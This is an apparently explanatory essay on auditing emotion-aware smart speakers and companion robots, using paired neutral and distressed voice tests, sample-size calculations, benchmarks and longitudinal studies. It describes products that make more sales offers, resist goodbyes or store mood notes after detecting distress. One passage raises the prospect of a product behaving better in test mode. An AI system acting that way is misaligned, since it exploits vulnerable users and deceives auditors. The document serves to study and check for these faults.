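Even if a maker trains its smart speaker carefully and lets a clinician's objection stop a release, it knows only how the model behaved before anyone took it home. The audits that tested classifiers on unfamiliar voices and children's faces don't fill that gap, because they checked whether the labels were right but not what a product did with them.

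Suppose Ruth is sad on 100 evenings, and her companion robot offers her ice cream on half of the evenings when it detects sadness. If it detects sadness on 40 of those evenings, it makes 20 offers. If an update raises that to 90, it makes 45, so the better classifier does more harm. A robot that misread her every night but never acted on the result would not cause this harm. An audit therefore has to compare what the system does when someone sounds distressed with what it does when they don't.

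### Why an unchanged reply proves little

If the replies don't change, the system may treat everyone alike, or it may have failed to detect the distress. In a study of frustration, *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) distinguished between these possibilities. They turned 353 tasks, such as mathematics and science questions, into speech. Each task had four versions, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice. Eight speech models answered the tasks and, in separate runs, labelled the voice.

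The frustrated voice made no detectable difference to accuracy for seven of the eight models. But when the wording was neutral, none of the eight labelled that voice "frustrated" in more than 3.1% of clips. Human listeners judged a sample of the voices correctly 65.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the steady accuracy is not evidence that these models would treat a frustrated person fairly once they could detect the frustration.

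The eighth model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, was 7.7 percentage points more accurate when the voice sounded frustrated, although it rarely reported detecting frustration. So asking a model what it detects isn't enough to tell whether a voice affects it. The frustration in this study was mild, synthetic and in English, and real sadness might produce different results.

### A paired test, step by step

The auditor starts with things people say to a kitchen speaker, such as a question about algebra, a request for something to do, or a remark about dinner. An adult and a child each record every sentence twice, once in a neutral voice and once in a distressed one. Because the words stay the same, any reliable difference between the system's responses to the neutral and distressed recordings must come from the voice.

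An audit can use synthetic speech, so no child has to pretend to be miserable. For *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) made child and adult speech by cloning synthetic voices, filtered the clips with software and checked the outliers by hand.

Listeners who don't know the purpose of the test should then check that every clip conveys the intended emotion. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) found that the human actors in an existing collection often failed to express the intended emotion clearly. The listeners should also check how old each speaker sounds. *MedVoiceBias* (2025) compared the stated age and gender of 200 speakers with how they sounded, and found a mismatch for 23%.

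The system may also misjudge age. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) reports how often models placed child speakers above 13. Giving the models a child's voice instead of a transcript lowered their estimates towards the true age by 1.0 to 7.0 years, depending on the model. A device that works from transcripts may therefore overestimate Leo's age and never apply its rules for young children.

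Next, the auditor puts the device in a quiet room, links its account to a second adult's phone so that it can send alerts, and plays the clips through a loudspeaker in random order. Every run starts with an empty memory so that a distressed run can't affect the neutral one after it. After a fixed number of exchanges, the recorded voice says goodbye. The auditor then compares five things.

| What to compare | How to measure it | A worrying difference after distress |
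|---|---|---|
| Replies | Raters compare them without knowing which voice came first | A simpler explanation than the person asked for |
| Offers | Count the runs that mention a product or paid service | More offers |
| Session length | Count the device's attempts to continue after the goodbye | More attempts |
| Stored memories | Export the account's memory after each run | An entry about mood |
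| Alerts | Check the second adult's phone | A message based on tone alone |

Two further sets of runs make the results easier to interpret. Repeating the neutral clip shows how much the replies vary by chance. Playing a clip of a very strong emotion shows whether the system can detect it at all. In Luo and colleagues' study, seven of the eight models detected acted anger in 73% to 100% of clips.

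If the system responds differently to adult and child voices, testing it with typed transcripts would help to locate the cause. When Ambilduke and colleagues replaced speech with transcripts, the models still favoured stereotypes about women and older people, which suggests that much of the bias came from the underlying language model.

The product's rules determine what counts as a failure. Under the ten clauses proposed earlier, a softer voice may be acceptable for an adult who has agreed to it, but extra offers are not. For a child of Leo's age, each of the five rows should be the same for the neutral and distressed voices.

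### How many runs it takes

Suppose the speaker offers to sell something in 3% of neutral runs and 6% of distressed ones. The number of runs needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. With these rates, n = 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.0291) / 0.0009, or about 745. The auditor would expect about 45 offers in the distressed runs and 22 in the neutral ones. With 100 runs of each, the expected counts would be 6 and 3, a gap that chance could easily produce.

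Four conditions require 2,980 runs. At two minutes each, that is about 100 hours of playback, or ten hours with ten devices running in parallel in separate rooms. Other questions require more playback.

| Question | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| Do offers rise from 3% to 6%? | 745 |
| Do they, if the auditor also tests four other outcomes? | 1,110 |
| Do offers rise from 3% to 6% for a child but stay at 3% for an adult? | 1,250 |
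| Do alerts rise from 0.1% to 0.2%? | 23,500 |

The second row uses a stricter threshold because testing five independent outcomes at the 5% level would give a harmless device a 23% chance of failing at least one.

Some failures can be identified without a comparison, such as the speaker telling Tom even once how Ana sounded. If an auditor asks n times and gets no disclosure, the true disclosure rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence), so 3,000 attempts without a disclosure would suggest a rate below one in 1,000. That could still mean up to 100 disclosures if someone in each of 100,000 homes asked once.

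The runs also have to include many voices and sentences, because playing one recording 745 times would reveal very little about how the system responds to other children. Luo and colleagues used 55 voices.

### An audit of Alexa and advertising

In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison on real Echo speakers, but varied people's interests instead of their emotions. They gave each of nine speakers an interest, such as fashion or pets, by installing 50 Alexa apps on that subject and talking to them with a computer-generated voice. A tenth speaker had no apps. Each of the ten speakers had its own Amazon account and internet address, and a router recorded where it sent data. The researchers then visited websites while logged in to each account and recorded how much advertisers bid to show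 ads.

Installing the apps did not discernibly change the bids. After the conversations, six of the nine accounts attracted significantly higher bids than the control. The median bid for the pets account was about five times the control's, and some bids on other accounts reached 30 times the control's average. Iqbal and colleagues also asked Amazon for its data on the accounts, and the data listed inferred interests for three of them. Amazon's policies had not clearly disclosed this practice before the research.

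The study used only one speaker per interest, so a peculiarity of one account could be mistaken for an effect of the interest, though the similar bids before the conversations make that less likely. Encryption also prevented the researchers from reading what the speakers sent, so they could identify only the recipients. The study provides no evidence that Amazon targets advertisements based on sadness, and according to the study, Amazon did not at that time use voice recordings directly to target advertisements. To test whether sadness affects targeting, an auditor could give many speakers identical commands, half of them in a sad voice, and compare the bids.

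Researchers can measure spoken recommendations in the same way. *VIBE* (2026) found that one speech model steered female speakers towards cosmetics and designer handbags and male speakers towards electronics and menswear.

### What behaviour benchmarks add

A paired test can show that a device acts differently when someone is distressed, but a device that encourages everyone equally to become attached to it would pass. Benchmarks can detect that kind of behaviour. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) used Reddit users' accounts of AI companionship to list typical user behaviours, such as naming a chatbot or calling it a friend. Three language models wrote 368 messages showing these behaviours, four other models replied, and a further model judged the replies. All four models that replied encouraged companionship more often than they set boundaries. The paper concludes that boundaries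 weaken as users become more vulnerable, although OpenAI's o3-mini set them comparatively often with vulnerable users.

An AI judge can be consistently wrong. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused the benchmark with three AI judges, and the three gave three different answers in only about 1.57% of cases. That makes the scores more stable, but it doesn't show that Ruth or a clinician would agree with the scores.

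HumaneBench tests whether a model still behaves well when given bad instructions. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) reports that the benchmark's makers tested 15 models on 800 scenarios under three conditions: with no special instructions, with instructions to protect people's wellbeing, and with instructions to disregard it. All 15 behaved acceptably by default, but only four still did when told to disregard wellbeing. Building Humane Technology's *Can AI Be Humane?*, which gives an earlier count of 14 models, reports that nearly all of them struggled to respect users' attention. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, but the design is still useful for domestic AI. The maker of a kitchen speaker writes instructions that the family never sees, so a good score for the underlying model doesn't show that the finished product will behave well.

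In October 2026, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues published a much larger successor, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, using matched teenage and adult characters. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the evaluations that looked for it, but avoided the specified harm in only 53.1% of the evaluations that looked for harm. Human experts agreed with the AI judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

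Each conversation lasted six turns, which can reveal some habits that a single reply would not. But across the 809 measures, each of the ten models had only six conversations per measure. A behaviour that occurred 3% of the time would have only a 17% chance of appearing in at least one of the six. The benchmark is therefore better for ranking models on common faults than for finding rare ones.

Subtle distress is another weak point. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes clinician-designed role plays by the company Mpathic, in which chatbots generally handled explicit suicide risk better than indirect signs of an eating disorder. A kitchen speaker would mostly encounter indirect signs, so an audit that used only explicit statements would make the speaker look safer than it is.

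### Following people for a month

Paired tests and benchmarks can't show whether Ruth will be lonelier by spring. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, combined two methods that come closer.

In one study, automated classifiers searched more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs such as loneliness or the use of a pet name. Nobody read the conversations for the study, and the researchers kept only the resulting categories. Among about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode, most rarely or never triggered a given classifier, but a few triggered one in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would have hidden this small group. The classifiers worked from transcripts, so they could not detect whether ChatGPT's voice had softened.

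The team also surveyed users, and 4,076 replied. Respondents who called ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the classifiers detected something real.

The other method was a randomised trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed 28 days of using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person an engaging voice, a neutral voice or text, and either personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. On average, participants ended the month less lonely but socialised less. Those who used ChatGPT most reported more emotional dependence and less contact with people.

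The trial can't show that heavy use caused this, because participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked more. It also had no group without a chatbot. Voice was associated with better outcomes than text, but only after the researchers adjusted for time spent, and that adjustment may hide part of the harm if an engaging voice keeps people talking longer. The heaviest tenth of users most often had the engaging voice and no set topic.

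In a 2026 study, Sharma and colleagues also classified Claude conversations automatically and summarized them without quoting users. When they checked their first filter, it kept almost 90% of the conversations they were looking for, so even a careful automated search can miss about one in ten.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a model every weekday for four weeks. The trial randomly varied how strongly the model sought a relationship. In the first session, people rated relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than relationship-avoiding versions. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. But people who used the relationship-seeking versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, and that difference grew over the month. Four weeks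 of use brought no discernible psychological or social benefit. A test run only in the first week would have overestimated the appeal and missed the growing attachment.

Other evidence is less worrying. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial with 183 people in which a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, and word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. But *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower wellbeing through less contact with people. Both studies followed individuals, so they can't show what happens when a family shares one device.

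### What outsiders can't see

When a speech model adapts to tone without producing a label, an outside auditor can examine only its replies. Luo and colleagues studied two models whose internal workings are public. They trained a simple program on the numbers inside each model's audio encoder, and it picked out the frustrated clip from a pair 67% and 69% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The models' own labels were at chance. Nobody outside Amazon can run this test on Nova 2 Sonic, because its internal workings are not public.

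Memory is also hard to inspect from a test account, which has no history. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead studied histories that 80 ChatGPT users had requested under the GDPR and donated. These contained 2,050 memory entries. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without a detected request from the user. About 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions, though this figure is approximate because a language model did most of the sorting.

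Data donation would be riskier in Ana's home. If she downloaded the history of the family's shared account, she could read whatever the system had stored about Mia, so the audit would disclose Mia's feelings. The maker would first have to separate the entries by person.

Silent updates, such as Amazon's change to Nova 2 Sonic in May 2026, can make a good audit obsolete within a week. An auditor could keep a device running permanently and play it about 107 clips a day in each condition, or 745 a week. If the rate of offers doubled from 3% to 6%, the auditor would probably detect it within a week or so.

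### Auditing without recording families

Makers could make auditing easier by adding a test mode that lets an approved auditor keep the model version constant, erase the memory between runs and check whether the model received information about tone of voice. But a product might behave better in test mode than in normal use, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when their software detected an emissions test. Auditors should therefore repeat some runs on smart speakers bought in a shop without telling the maker.

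Logs would help with auditing if they recorded the system's actions instead of conversations. A useful entry might contain the model version and the type of action, such as an offer, an alert or a new memory, but no words, sound or emotion label. But a list of alerts with exact times could still reveal a lot about one family, so researchers should receive only totals.

The maker could measure the effect of tone of voice in real homes without finding out who was sad. In a random half of the homes that agreed to take part, it would remove the tone by converting speech to text before the system processed it. It would then compare how many homes in each half received an offer that week.

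Each device could also disguise its answer with the equivalent of a coin toss. On heads, it would report truthfully whether it had made an offer, and on tails it would report yes or no at random. If the true rate is p, the share of yes answers is p/2 + 1/4, so 3% becomes 26.5% and 6% becomes 28%. Researchers can estimate the true rates from these shares, but a yes from Ruth's home reveals little about Ruth. This method needs a larger sample, about 13,800 homes in each half instead of 745, which a large company could manage. Each home should report only once, because repeated answers would gradually reveal the truth.

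When an audit requires listening to whole conversations, auditors can furnish a flat and pay adults to spend a day there. They won't behave exactly like a tired family in the evening, but they can consent to being listened to.

### Who could require an audit

A maker has little reason to pay for an audit that might stop it from selling a product, so someone else has to require one. Regulators could make an audit a condition of sale, as China requires safety assessments of some human-like AI services. The EU could add an audit to its postponed requirements for high-risk systems.

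Large buyers can require audits without waiting for a law. The Guangxi region, for example, could have made a paired test part of its contract for companion robots. The maker should pay for the audit, but it shouldn't choose the auditor or be able to block publication. A family can't do much alone. Ana could say the same sentence to her speaker in two voices, but 20 attempts would be too few to distinguish a 3% rate from a 6% one.

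### How someone who was misread could complain

Suppose the speaker has described Dana as irritable, and Ana tells her. Dana has no account or settings, and she may not know which company made the device. In the EU, she can complain to a data protection authority and ask the company for the data it holds about her, but the company would first have to work out which data is hers.

A better process would start with a web address printed on the device. Dana could complain there without an account, and the company would not tell Ana. It would have to reply by a fixed date, delete any inference it could not justify, and let her appeal to someone outside the company. A parent or teacher could complain for Leo, and someone Ruth had chosen could complain for her.

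If the maker has deleted the conversation behind a complaint, as it should have, nobody can check what happened. An auditor could still test similar speech on the same model version. One complaint is weak evidence of a general fault, but several about the same behaviour should trigger a new audit. The auditor should also look for faults that produce few complaints, because people who never learn that a system misread them can't report it.

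### When a feature should go

The maker and the regulator should agree on the limits before anyone sees the results. Otherwise the maker will be tempted to explain away bad results. The table lists suggested limits for a speaker in a shared room.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| It tells one person another's mood outside an emergency, even once | Switch off the feature responsible at once |
| It makes more offers or resists more goodbyes after distress | Switch off adaptation to tone until a new audit finds no such effect |
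| It treats a young child differently when the child sounds distressed | Switch off adaptation for every voice it can't confirm is older |
| An update changes any of these results for the worse | Restore the previous version |
| The auditor can't establish whether tone affects it | Keep it out of shared rooms |

A maker shouldn't pass just because an audit found no significant difference, since a small audit will rarely find one. Even if offers appeared in exactly 3% of both neutral and distressed runs, 745 runs of each would leave a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points on the difference. Reducing that to one point would take about 2,240 runs per condition. The maker should pay for them, because it is asking families to trust the feature.

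Withdrawing emotion features can also do harm. If Ruth has talked to her robot every evening for a year and it starts behaving differently overnight, she may miss its old manner. If the fault isn't urgent, the maker could warn her and explain the change first. The maker should also build the emotion features so that it can remove them and delete the data they stored without disabling her fall detector.
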